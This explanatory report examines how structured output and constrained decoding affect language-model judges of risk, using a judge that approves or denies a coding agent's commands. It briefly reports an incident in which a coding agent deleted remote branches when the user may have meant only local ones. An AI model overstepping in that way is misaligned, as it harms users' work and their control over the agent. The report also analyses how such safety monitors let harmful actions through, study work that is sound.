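# Does forcing structured output change how well language models judge risk?

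## What does it mean to force a model's judgment into a structure?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of writing to predict what text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. People now use these models as judges, to grade exam answers, flag abusive messages or pick the better of two summaries. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the practice, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result, an explanation and sometimes advice on improving the item. A result that software acts on is the verdict, and the explanation is the rationale.

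Take a coding agent, a model that works on a programmer's computer by running commands. The programmer has asked it to free some disk space, and it proposes to delete a directory called `results_old`. Before the command runs, a second model reads the request and the command and has to answer in this form:

```json
{
  "reason": "The user wants disk space, but nothing shows that a copy of these results exists.",
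  "risk": "high",
  "decision": "deny"
}
```

The reason can be any text, but the risk must be low, medium or high, and the decision must be approve or deny. Ordinary code then reads only the decision field and either runs the command or drops it. If the judge writes an alarming reason and then "approve", the deletion still runs.

Models like this one already check actions in real products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks the coding agent's riskier actions before they run, in place of a person clicking "approve". People accepted 93% of those approval prompts. In one incident behind the design, which resembles the example, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (saved lines of work in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. According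 to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this check is now on by default for users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of single steps, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain. For an input $x$ and an output of just three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, the product is

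$$P(a, b, c \mid x) = P(a \mid x) \times P(b \mid x, a) \times P(c \mid x, a, b)$$

Each token in the output adds one factor, which is its probability given the input and the tokens already written. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities.

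Suppose the judge has written everything up to `"decision": "` and gives "deny" a probability of 0.8 and "approve" 0.2 (treating each word as a single token). At temperature 0 the verdict is deny, but at temperature 1 one call in five approves the deletion.

Those two probabilities depend only on the text before the decision, including the reason the judge has just written. If the decision field came first, the judge would commit to a verdict before writing any of its rationale, and would then write the rationale with the verdict already in its context. Many recent models also write hidden reasoning before the visible answer. That reasoning comes before the whole JSON object, so it can influence every field.

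### Why software needs a fixed form

JSON is a plain-text data format that puts named fields and their values inside braces. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields the JSON must have, their types and their allowed values. The schema for the deletion example requires three fields. The reason must be a string, and each of the other two must take its value from a fixed list, which programmers call an enum.

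Developers want this because code can't act on a paragraph. *Structured outputs in vLLM* (2025), an article by Red Hat engineers about a popular program for running models, gives a hypothetical example in which a model is asked to choose between red, blue and green and answers, "While I don't see color, I think green is a lovely option." A program that expects one word can't use that answer. Models that do attempt JSON still make small mistakes, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, lists broken syntax, missing fields and inconsistent types. These mistakes matter more when models work in chains, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input, as Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) points out.

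### Degrees of forcing

A developer can impose a form loosely or tightly. From loosest to tightest, the options for the deletion example look like this:

| Degree of forcing | What the judge returns | What the developer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, read by a parser | A paragraph that ends "so I would not run this" | Nothing about the form |
| Prompted format | Usually the three-field object, perhaps with prose around it | Nothing, though a broken object is easy to detect |
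| JSON mode | Some JSON object | It parses, but fields and values may be wrong |
| Schema with constrained decoding | The three fields with allowed values | The form, apart from refusals and cut-off answers |
| Bare label | `deny` | One short word to check, with no rationale |

When a model answers in free text, the parser may misread its judgment. A program that searches for the word "deny" will find it in "I see no ground to deny this."

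A prompted format requests a structure in the prompt but does not enforce it. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tried four such requests on 37 models, mostly from 2024, that they wanted to use as judges of harmful content: a verdict at the end of the text, a verdict in double brackets, a JSON object somewhere in the text, and a JSON object alone. They used only 15 test items and checked only the form of the output. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably produced the brackets and the embedded JSON. Few returned JSON alone every time, and results for the verdict at the end were uneven. Seven models produced valid JSON too rarely to go on to the next stage. Large, expensive models could also make formatting errors. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro left off closing brackets, and the two researchers had to write a more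 lenient parser to keep it in the study.

OpenAI launched JSON mode next, in 2023. It did not guarantee any particular schema, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). An answer such as `{"verdict": "probably fine"}` is valid JSON, but code that looks for a decision field can't use it. The prompt must also ask for JSON. Otherwise, according to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, the model may produce an endless stream of blank space.

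Constrained decoding enforces the schema as the model generates its output. The provider turns the schema into a grammar, and at each step the software blocks every token that would break it. Once the judge has written `"decision": "`, it can choose only tokens that begin "approve" or "deny". *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for pulling data out of documents, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode of this kind. In its runs with prompted formats, stray commas and truncated objects made up 39% of the errors, and constrained decoding should in principle remove them. But in constrained mode, all three providers rejected the benchmark's schema for résumés, while the prompted format gave valid output in 26 of 42 attempts.

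The guarantee also has exceptions. A model may refuse the request, leaving no decision field to read. An answer that reaches its length limit may stop before the object is complete. Anthropic adds that its models sometimes return an allowed value with different capitalization, so a case-sensitive check for "deny" could miss "Deny".

A bare label contains only the verdict. For example, in the first stage of Anthropic's check for its coding agent, the model emits one token, yes to block or no to allow.

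Enforcing a structure doesn't make the verdict right. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to schedule a 30-minute meeting with Leo. Under an enforced schema, the model produced a valid calendar object with the right date, time and guest, but a duration of 180 minutes. Any calendar program would have accepted it. Similarly, the deletion judge could return a valid "approve" for the wrong directory.

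### What else changes when the format changes

Suppose the developer of the deletion judge replaces the prompt "Is it safe to run this command? Think it through." with the three-field schema, and the judge starts letting harmful deletions through. The switch changed at least five things, so JSON isn't necessarily the cause.

The permitted tokens changed, because the decoder now blocks some of them.

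The model also has less room to reason, because the reason field is meant for a sentence, while a free answer could run to a page. Some schemas leave out a rationale altogether. Adding a field for step-by-step thinking may trigger a refusal on Anthropic's service, and the guide recommends asking for a short explanation instead. One way around this, among the nine output modes that Ray compares, is to let the model solve the problem freely and package the answer as JSON afterwards.

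Developers can easily change the order of fields by accident. OpenAI returns fields in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic does too, but puts required fields before optional ones. So a developer who lists the reason first but marks it as optional will get the risk, then the decision, then the reason, even though the setting appears to control only whether a field may be missing.

Turning on a schema can change the prompt in ways the developer may never see. Anthropic's service, for example, automatically adds a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) describing the expected format. A tester who sends that service the same prompt with and without a schema is therefore testing the effect of the added instructions as well as the decoder. The schema's field names are also new text, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained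 Decoding* (2026) investigates whether models treat them as instructions.

Finally, the available answers changed. In free text, the judge could reply that someone should first ask the user about backups. The schema doesn't allow that answer, so the judge has to approve or deny even when it's unsure. OpenAI warns that a model will keep trying to fill the schema even when the input doesn't fit it, and may make up values. OpenAI's service also requires every field, so the judge can't leave the risk blank unless the developer allows "null" as a value.

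A plain comparison of free text with JSON mixes all five, but better experiments separate them. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks, and varied the information about the format in the prompt separately from whether the decoder enforced it. Comparing two runs with the same prompt but different decoding then isolates the effect of blocking tokens. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) sort constraints by what they remove. In the deletion example, the braces and field names are a format constraint, and the closed list of approve and deny is a validity constraint. A rule that the reason must first list the affected files would be a reasoning constraint, since it restricts how the judge reaches its answer. Researchers still disagree about which part is responsible when accuracy falls.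 Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request for a format, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it mainly to enforcement.

### Measuring the verdicts

Testing whether any of these changes matters requires items whose true status is known. The ten invented deletions below are listed with the judge's verdict on each and its confidence that the verdict is right.

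| | Directory | Truth | Verdict | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build cache | harmless | approve | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | Packages that anyone can reinstall | harmless | approve | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | Live customer database | harmful | deny | 0.9 | yes |
| 4 | The user's home directory | harmful | deny | 0.9 | yes |
| 5 | Empty temporary folder | harmless | approve | 0.8 | yes |
| 6 | Only copy of some results | harmful | deny | 0.8 | yes |
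| 7 | Colleague's folder on a shared disk | harmful | approve | 0.8 | no |
| 8 | Old logs the user named | harmless | deny | 0.8 | no |
| 9 | Duplicate download | harmless | approve | 0.6 | yes |
| 10 | Test output with "prod" in its name | harmless | deny | 0.6 | no |

Accuracy is the share of right verdicts, here 7 of 10. It treats all errors alike, and for a safety check they aren't alike. Taking "harmful" as the positive class, as one would "ill" in a medical test, gives two separate error rates:

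$$\text{false approval rate} = \frac{\text{harmful items approved}}{\text{all harmful items}} = \frac{1}{4} = 25\%$$

$$\text{false block rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items denied}}{\text{all harmless items}} = \frac{2}{6} \approx 33\%$$

Statisticians call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. A judge can have high accuracy even when one of these rates is high. For example, if one deletion in a hundred is harmful, a judge that approves everything is 99% accurate but has a false approval rate of 100%.

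Anthropic reports false block and false approval rates for its coding agent's two-stage check. The first stage, which gives a quick yes-or-no answer, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and let through 6.6% of harmful ones in a sample of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. Adding a second stage that reasons before it answers reduced the false block rate to 0.4% but raised the false approval rate to 17%, or about nine of the 52. These results don't isolate the effect of giving a reasoned verdict instead of a bare label, because the first stage is also told to err on the side of blocking, while the second is told to reason carefully. The second stage also sees only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can overturn blocks but not approvals, and adding it could never lower the false approval rate.

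### Measuring the confidence

The confidence column can come from the token probability, such as the 0.8 the model gave to "deny" above, or from verbalized confidence, a number or phrase the model writes in its answer, for example in an extra field. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the two can differ, with one well calibrated and the other not.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the judge is right: of all verdicts given with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps by bin size:

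$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The table has three confidence levels, which can serve as bins. All four verdicts at 0.9 are right, as are two of the four at 0.8 and one of the two at 0.6. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, where 0 would be perfect. This value depends heavily on the choice of bins. With all ten verdicts in one bin, average confidence is 0.80, accuracy is 0.70, and the ECE drops to 0.10, although the judge hasn't changed.

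Discrimination is a different property. It is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and it is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, if every right verdict is paired with every wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right verdict has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong verdicts make 21 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 14 and equal confidence in 5, so the AUROC is (14 + 2.5)/21, or 0.79. A perfect score is 1, and chance gives 0.5.

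The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the table gives 0.192.

If we replace every value in the confidence column with 0.7, the judge's overall accuracy, all the judgments fall into one bin. That bin's accuracy and average confidence are both 0.7, so the calibration error is zero.

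| | Confidence as in the table | 0.7 for every verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.210 |

The constant looks ideal by ECE, but it doesn't help a developer decide which verdicts to double-check. With the original scores, the developer could send every verdict below 0.9 to a person, who would find all three errors by checking six verdicts. With the constant, the developer could only send all ten or none. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a degenerate case, but training can push a real model in the same direction. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for calibrated confidence. The model's ECE fell, but its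 AUROC didn't improve.

In this report, AUROC without further description measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Many papers on classifiers instead use it for how well a score separates harmful items from harmless ones. Computing that version from the ten verdicts means turning each confidence into a probability of harm, so a denial at 0.8 becomes 0.8 and an approval at 0.8 becomes 0.2. The result is 0.83. With the constant 0.7 it is still 0.71, because the verdicts themselves carry information about harm even when the confidence adds none.

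### Measuring agreement between repeated calls

All of these measures take one verdict per item, yet at temperatures above 0 the same judge can answer the same question differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures this with a flip rate, the share of $N$ identical calls that depart from the most common verdict:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{calls that return the most common verdict}}{N}$$

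If the deletion judge denies a command in seven of ten calls and approves it in three, the flip rate is 30%. Some studies instead report how often two calls agree. Ten calls form 45 pairs, of which 21 agree on deny and 3 on approve, so pairwise agreement is only 53%. Neither figure measures accuracy, since a judge that approves every deletion, including harmful ones, never flips.

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers 50 times per question at temperature 1. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the answers in each pair were picked to be close in quality, so clearer cases would probably flip less. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them, as it should in theory. Providers process many requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change the choice when the two answers are close.

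## What does constrained decoding do to the probability of a verdict?

Constrained decoding runs a parser alongside the model. The parser is an ordinary program that tracks where the unfinished output stands in the grammar built from the schema. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) describes the loop that most systems share. Before each new token, the parser determines which tokens the grammar allows next. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking), scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one, and then picks a token as usual.

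Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the output so far and $A$ the set of tokens the parser allows next. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v \mid x, y)$, its probability after masking is

$$q(v \mid x, y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid x, y)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w \mid x, y)} & \text{if } v \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

### When the odds between labels survive

Suppose the deletion judge has reached its decision field and each label is a single token. The formula divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels when we compare them:

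$$\frac{q(\text{approve})}{q(\text{deny})} = \frac{p(\text{approve})}{p(\text{deny})}$$

If "deny" was more likely than "approve" before masking, it is still more likely afterwards. If a tester runs the judge with and without the mask at temperature 0 and the verdict switches from one label to the other, the cause must be something other than the mask's effect on those two probabilities.

This result holds only if the text before the verdict is the same in both runs, and the mask may already have changed that text. Suppose the model gives most of its probability for the risk field to "critical", which the schema doesn't allow. The mask forces one of the three permitted words, perhaps "high", and the model then computes its decision from text that contains "high" instead of "critical".

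Even when the odds survive, something is lost. Take some invented numbers: the model gives "approve" 0.30, "deny" 0.20, and 0.45 to "ask", the opening of "ask the user whether a backup exists". The last 0.05 is spread over other tokens. The allowed tokens sum to 0.50, so masking gives

$$q(\text{approve}) = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.60 \qquad q(\text{deny}) = \frac{0.20}{0.50} = 0.40$$

The odds of "approve" to "deny" are still three to two. But at temperature 0, the mask changes the judge's output from a request for more information to an approval of the deletion, and this change can't be detected from the output alone. A judge that gave "approve" 0.003 and "deny" 0.002 would also end up at 60% and 40%, although it had put almost all its probability on other answers. The two cases differ in the total probability of "approve" and "deny" before masking, which is 0.50 in the first and 0.005 in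 the second. The software can log this total only if it has access to the probabilities before masking.

### When a label shares its opening with a forbidden answer

Masking can also change the odds. Suppose the schema allows "safe" and "unsafe" but not "unclear", and the model writes "unsafe" as two tokens, "un" and "safe". In this example, again with illustrative numbers, the first token is "un" with probability 0.5 and "safe" with probability 0.4. After "un", the model completes "unsafe" with probability 0.1 and "unclear" with probability 0.9.

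A faithful way to apply the schema would be to take the model's probabilities for complete answers, drop the forbidden answers and rescale the rest. "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and "safe" has 0.4, so "unsafe" should get 0.05/0.45, or 11%.

Step-by-step masking gives a different result. At the first token, both "un" and "safe" can still lead to an allowed label, so the mask keeps both, and "un" gets a probability of 0.5/0.9, or 56%. At the next token, the mask removes "unclear", which leaves "unsafe" as the only way to finish.

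| Complete answer | Model's own probability | Restricted to allowed labels | Step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.40 | 89% | 44% |
| unsafe | 0.05 | 11% | 56% |
| unclear | 0.45 | – | – |
| anything else | 0.10 | – | – |

Constrained decoding has moved all the probability of "unclear" to "unsafe", because both words start with "un". At temperature 0 the judge therefore returns "unsafe", even though the model originally assigned it one eighth the probability of "safe".

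Here the error would block something harmless, but with other labels it could cause a false approval. Suppose the schema allows only "harmless" and "dangerous", and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits both "harmless" and "harmful" after "harm". With the same probabilities as before, the model gives "harm" 0.5 and "dangerous" 0.4, and it continues "harm" to "harmful" nine times in ten. It therefore puts 85% of its probability on "harmful" or "dangerous". Because the mask blocks "harmful", "harm" can only continue to "harmless", so the masked judge returns "harmless" 56% of the time, and every time at temperature 0.

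To get the faithful result, the software would have to weight each token by its prospects:

$$p^*(v) \propto p(v \mid x, y) \times c(v)$$

Here $c(v)$ is the probability that the model, continuing freely after $v$, would finish with an output the schema allows. In the first example $c$ is 0.1 for "un" and 1 for "safe", which gives the 11%. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantity expected future grammaticality and points out that masking in effect sets it to 1 for every token that isn't an immediate dead end. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) also notes that a mask guarantees a valid output but doesn't in general reproduce the model's own distribution over valid outputs. According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the masked distribution matches the model's own distribution over valid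 outputs at a given step only if $c$ is the same for every allowed token.

Even when each verdict is a single token, masking can turn a conditional approval into an unconditional one. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "deny" 0.4, but three times in four it would continue "approve" with "after making a backup". The schema permits only a closing quotation mark there, so the model can't add the condition. Without masking, plain approval has a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and denial has 0.40, so plain approval makes up 27% of the answers that fit the schema. Masking preserves the odds between the two tokens, which raises plain approval to 60%.

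### How large the distortion gets

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with the same structure as "safe" and "unsafe". A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. These 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so 00000 should come up 1 time in 17. With masking it comes up half the time, because the first digit is 0 in half of all runs and the mask then forces the rest to be 0. An initial 0 corresponds to "un", with a $c$ of 1/16.

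They adapted this grammar from Park and colleagues, who had used it with a real model. When prompted for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct produced one about 90% of the time without the grammar but only 30% of the time with it, because it kept producing 00000.

The same problem occurs in real code. *AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Jia Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing a call to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to find the rank of a matrix. The model assigns `matrix_rank` a probability of 57.44%, but the installed version of PyTorch no longer has that function. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, has 0.20%. With masking, `matrix_power` rises to 57.70%. The model can still start with "matrix" because other available functions begin that way. The mask then blocks "rank", leaving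 only continuations to which the model assigns very low probability.

Nie and colleagues measured the problem on short JSON outputs, which are closer to a verdict. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.44 in the invented "safe" and "unsafe" example. With Qwen3-8B and JSON formats that had between 3 and 24 valid outputs, the distance between masking and the faithful distribution ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, so the example isn't extreme. But they compared distributions at temperature 1 and didn't check whether the answers were right, and none of the tasks was a risk judgment.

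### Tokens that don't line up with the grammar

All of this depends on how the model splits text into tokens, which don't match the units of the grammar. A JSON parser works with units such as a brace, a colon or a quoted string, but a model's token may cover several of these units or only part of one. For instance, a single token might hold a space and an opening quotation mark. This mismatch is called token misalignment.

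The software therefore has to work out what state the parser would be in after each token in the vocabulary. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, do this by building a lookup table in advance. They say existing tools took tens of minutes to do this for common grammars. Their tool builds the table about 18 times faster than a comparable one, then takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token to compute the mask. They also found bugs in existing tools, some of which blocked tokens that the grammar allows. Such a bug could block the usual token for a label, so that the model has to spell the label out with several shorter tokens.

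Some tools build the mask too strictly, allowing only tokens that match a single grammar unit and blocking "bridge tokens" that span two. The model can still write valid JSON, but it has to use unusual tokens, which become context for everything that follows. In a test by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Mistral 7B solved 41.5% of a set of school math problems in JSON without a mask, 30.8% with a strict mask, and 41.8% with a mask that allowed bridge tokens.

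Other tools save time by inserting fixed text such as `{"decision": "` themselves, but this text may be split into tokens differently from how the model would have written it. One remedy, called token healing, removes the last inserted token and has the model write the same text again, possibly as part of a different token. The boundary between inserted and generated text matters for a verdict because the label comes right after the inserted quotation mark.

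Misalignment also makes it harder to guarantee one token per label. A decoder that allows "approve" also allows fragments such as "app" or "a", which could begin a different answer. Models usually put most of their probability on the standard token, so the effect is probably small. But a developer can't tell from the schema how a label will be split, because the same label may be one token in one model and two in another, and a preceding space or quotation mark can change the split.

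### Getting back to the model's own distribution

The simplest repair is rejection sampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software lets the model write freely and discards any output that breaks the form. The remaining outputs follow the faithful distribution exactly. In the "safe" and "unsafe" example, 45% of answers are valid, so the software needs 2.2 attempts on average. Long outputs can take many more attempts. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each token has probability $p$ of breaking the rules, an output of $d$ tokens takes about $1/(1-p)^d$ attempts. With a 1% risk per token and 500 tokens, that's about 150.

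Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm, ASAp, that corrects its estimates of $c$ as it samples. It starts with ordinary masking, setting $c$ to 1 for every allowed token. After each sample, it measures how much probability the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates to match. If it drew "unsafe" first, it would find that only a tenth of the probability after "un" leads to an allowed output, and the next draw would have the correct 11% chance of producing "unsafe".

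With enough samples, ASAp converges on the faithful distribution, but this can take a long time. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B, mostly on small programming tasks. On one problem where ASAp converged quickly, it found a correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for plain masking. On another where it converged slowly, it found one 69 times, compared with 363 for plain masking. ASAp also suits a judge badly, because its first sample is no better than one from plain masking and a judge usually gives only one verdict per item. The next item has a different prompt and different probabilities, so the estimates would have to start again from 1.

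Backtracking makes the correction within a single output. When the mask has removed a lot of probability, AdapTrack goes back to earlier tokens and either keeps or replaces them. In the PyTorch example, "matrix" started with a probability of 60.46% but should have only 0.55% once "rank" is ruled out. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise switches to another token. For the verdict, it would keep "un" one time in five, which lowers the probability of "un" from 56% to 11%.

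Yongmin Li and colleagues tested this by having models complete function names in TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. When the correct name required a prefix that the models rarely wrote, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B got 18% right with masking and 55% with AdapTrack. On real code from GitHub, the figures were 36% and 49%. Across four models, AdapTrack called the model 20% to 60% more often than masking did, depending on the library version. Going back at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

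Approximately aligned decoding also backtracks, but gives up exactness to save time. After an error, it usually keeps the text up to a recent point where the model had more than one likely continuation, and resumes from there. Melcer and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it by asking Mistral-7B-Instruct to write without a given vowel. Human raters scored the quality of its texts at 4.52 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for plain masking, which often produced misspelled words. The method used about 4 model evaluations per token of output, whereas ASAp used 321 and often produced only a few words before it reached the limit.

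Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a small model to estimate $c$ in advance. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs and record which are valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token, and its predictions are used to adjust the masked probabilities. They tested this with a Mistral model on 14 grammars for writing small programs to a logical specification. The KL divergence between the output distribution and the faithful one (zero when the two match) was four to five times smaller than with masking. The simpler version of their method took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking came closest to the faithful distribution on one.

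When used for judging risk, this correction has a weakness that those tasks wouldn't reveal. The parser is in the same state at the start of every verdict, whatever the command. A small model given only this state and the next token can learn how often "un" leads to "unclear" on average, but it can't identify which commands are unclear. It would lower the probability of "unsafe" by the same factor for a plainly dangerous deletion as for an ambiguous one.

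Another option is to retrain the judge. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains models under the mask, rewarding outputs that have high probability under the original model and preserve information about the input. In one task, the model had to classify scientific abstracts by field and subfield and return the answer as JSON. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.48 to 0.56 out of 1. Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs instead of one, reached 0.51 without training, whereas GrammarRL requires retraining whenever the grammar changes.

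Beam search would help with "safe" and "unsafe" only if it ranked the answers by the model's original probabilities, which are 0.40 for "safe" and 0.05 for "unsafe". After masking, the rescaled probabilities are 0.44 for "safe" and 0.56 for "unsafe", so a search that compares them still picks "unsafe", the wrong answer. Tuccio and colleagues score their training outputs with the original probabilities for this reason.

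### What a short verdict needs

When there are only two or three possible verdicts, the software can compute exactly the model's original probability for each complete label, including the closing quotation mark, and rescale those probabilities to sum to 1. Nie and colleagues did the equivalent for their small JSON formats, and the gap disappeared. They consider exact correction practical today for schemas made up mostly of fixed lists. A version that used less computation by looking only one token ahead widened the gap on all three JSON formats in one comparison, so a partial correction can be worse than none.

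A developer who can't see the model's probabilities can still choose labels that help avoid this problem. It arises only when an allowed label and a likely forbidden answer begin with the same token. "Approve" and "deny" are less likely to cause it than "safe" and "unsafe", though it's worth checking this with the model's tokenizer.

The more elaborate methods are mainly useful for long outputs with strict rules, such as programs and database queries, which have too many valid answers to list. A judge's rationale is also long, but the grammar allows almost any text inside a JSON string, so $c$ should be nearly the same for most tokens and masking should do little harm.

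None of these repairs would let the model request more information in the first example, because the schema doesn't allow it. Even the faithful distribution gives 60% to "approve" and 40% to "deny", assuming the model would end its answer after either word. Rejection sampling would at least make the problem detectable, because the software would reject half of the drafts for not being verdicts.

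## Does asking for JSON make the answers less accurate?

Masking can shift probability between labels, but it takes experiments to find out how often this makes a judge wrong. Researchers have argued about this since August 2024, when Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format.

### The 2024 comparison

The study tested five models of the time on seven tasks. Three tasks took several steps of reasoning: solving school math problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them. The other four were classification tasks: choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, sorting financial text into five categories, deciding whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and classifying stereotypes in a paragraph.

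The models answered in free text or in a prompted format with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Three of them also answered in JSON mode. Each score for free text and prompted JSON averages nine wordings of the prompt. Another model, Claude 3 Haiku, picked the final answer out of the text, so that a crude parser would not count against free text. Some of the results, in percent correct:

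| Task | Model | Free text | Prompted JSON | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
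| | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Asking for JSON usually made answers less accurate on the reasoning tasks and more accurate on diagnosis. Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, though Llama did better on math in JSON mode than when it was only prompted for JSON. When a model answered in free text and then converted its answer to the required format, most scores stayed close to those for free text.

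GPT-3.5's accuracy on last letters collapsed in JSON mode because it always put the answer before the reason, so it had to answer before working anything out. When Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with an enforced schema, it scored 86.1% on last letters, compared with 83.1% in free text and 76.0% in JSON mode. On math it scored 91.7% with the schema and 94.6% in free text.

They suggest that JSON helped with classification because it narrowed the possible answers. The stereotype task, which is the closest of the seven to content moderation, gave mixed results. GPT-3.5 scored 73% in free text, 71% with prompted JSON and 78% in JSON mode. Llama scored 65%, 39% and 75%, and its score with prompted JSON varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

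### A reply from a company that sells structured generation

Kurt responded in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells tools for constrained decoding. The company had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check most of his criticisms.

The most serious criticism is that the prompts were unequal. Llama's recorded JSON-mode prompt for the last-letters task included an instruction to use "the tool", but it didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. The free-text prompt specified the answer format. This criticism holds, although the serving software may have added an unrecorded description of the tool. It doesn't apply to prompted JSON, though. Those prompts used the same task descriptions as the free-text prompts and specified the fields, yet GPT-3.5 still scored 27 points lower on math than with free text.

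Kurt is also right that JSON mode differs from constrained decoding with a schema, so results from JSON mode are weak evidence about a judge whose schema fixes the fields and their order.

The criticism of the parser is weaker. In one set of Llama's recorded free-text answers, a strict search pattern found 35% correct, Claude 3 Haiku found 57%, and a more flexible pattern that Kurt wrote by hand found 61%. Claude was therefore an imperfect parser, but in this set it undercounted the correct free-text answers. The gap between 35% and 61% does show that a developer who reads free text with a simple pattern can miss many correct answers.

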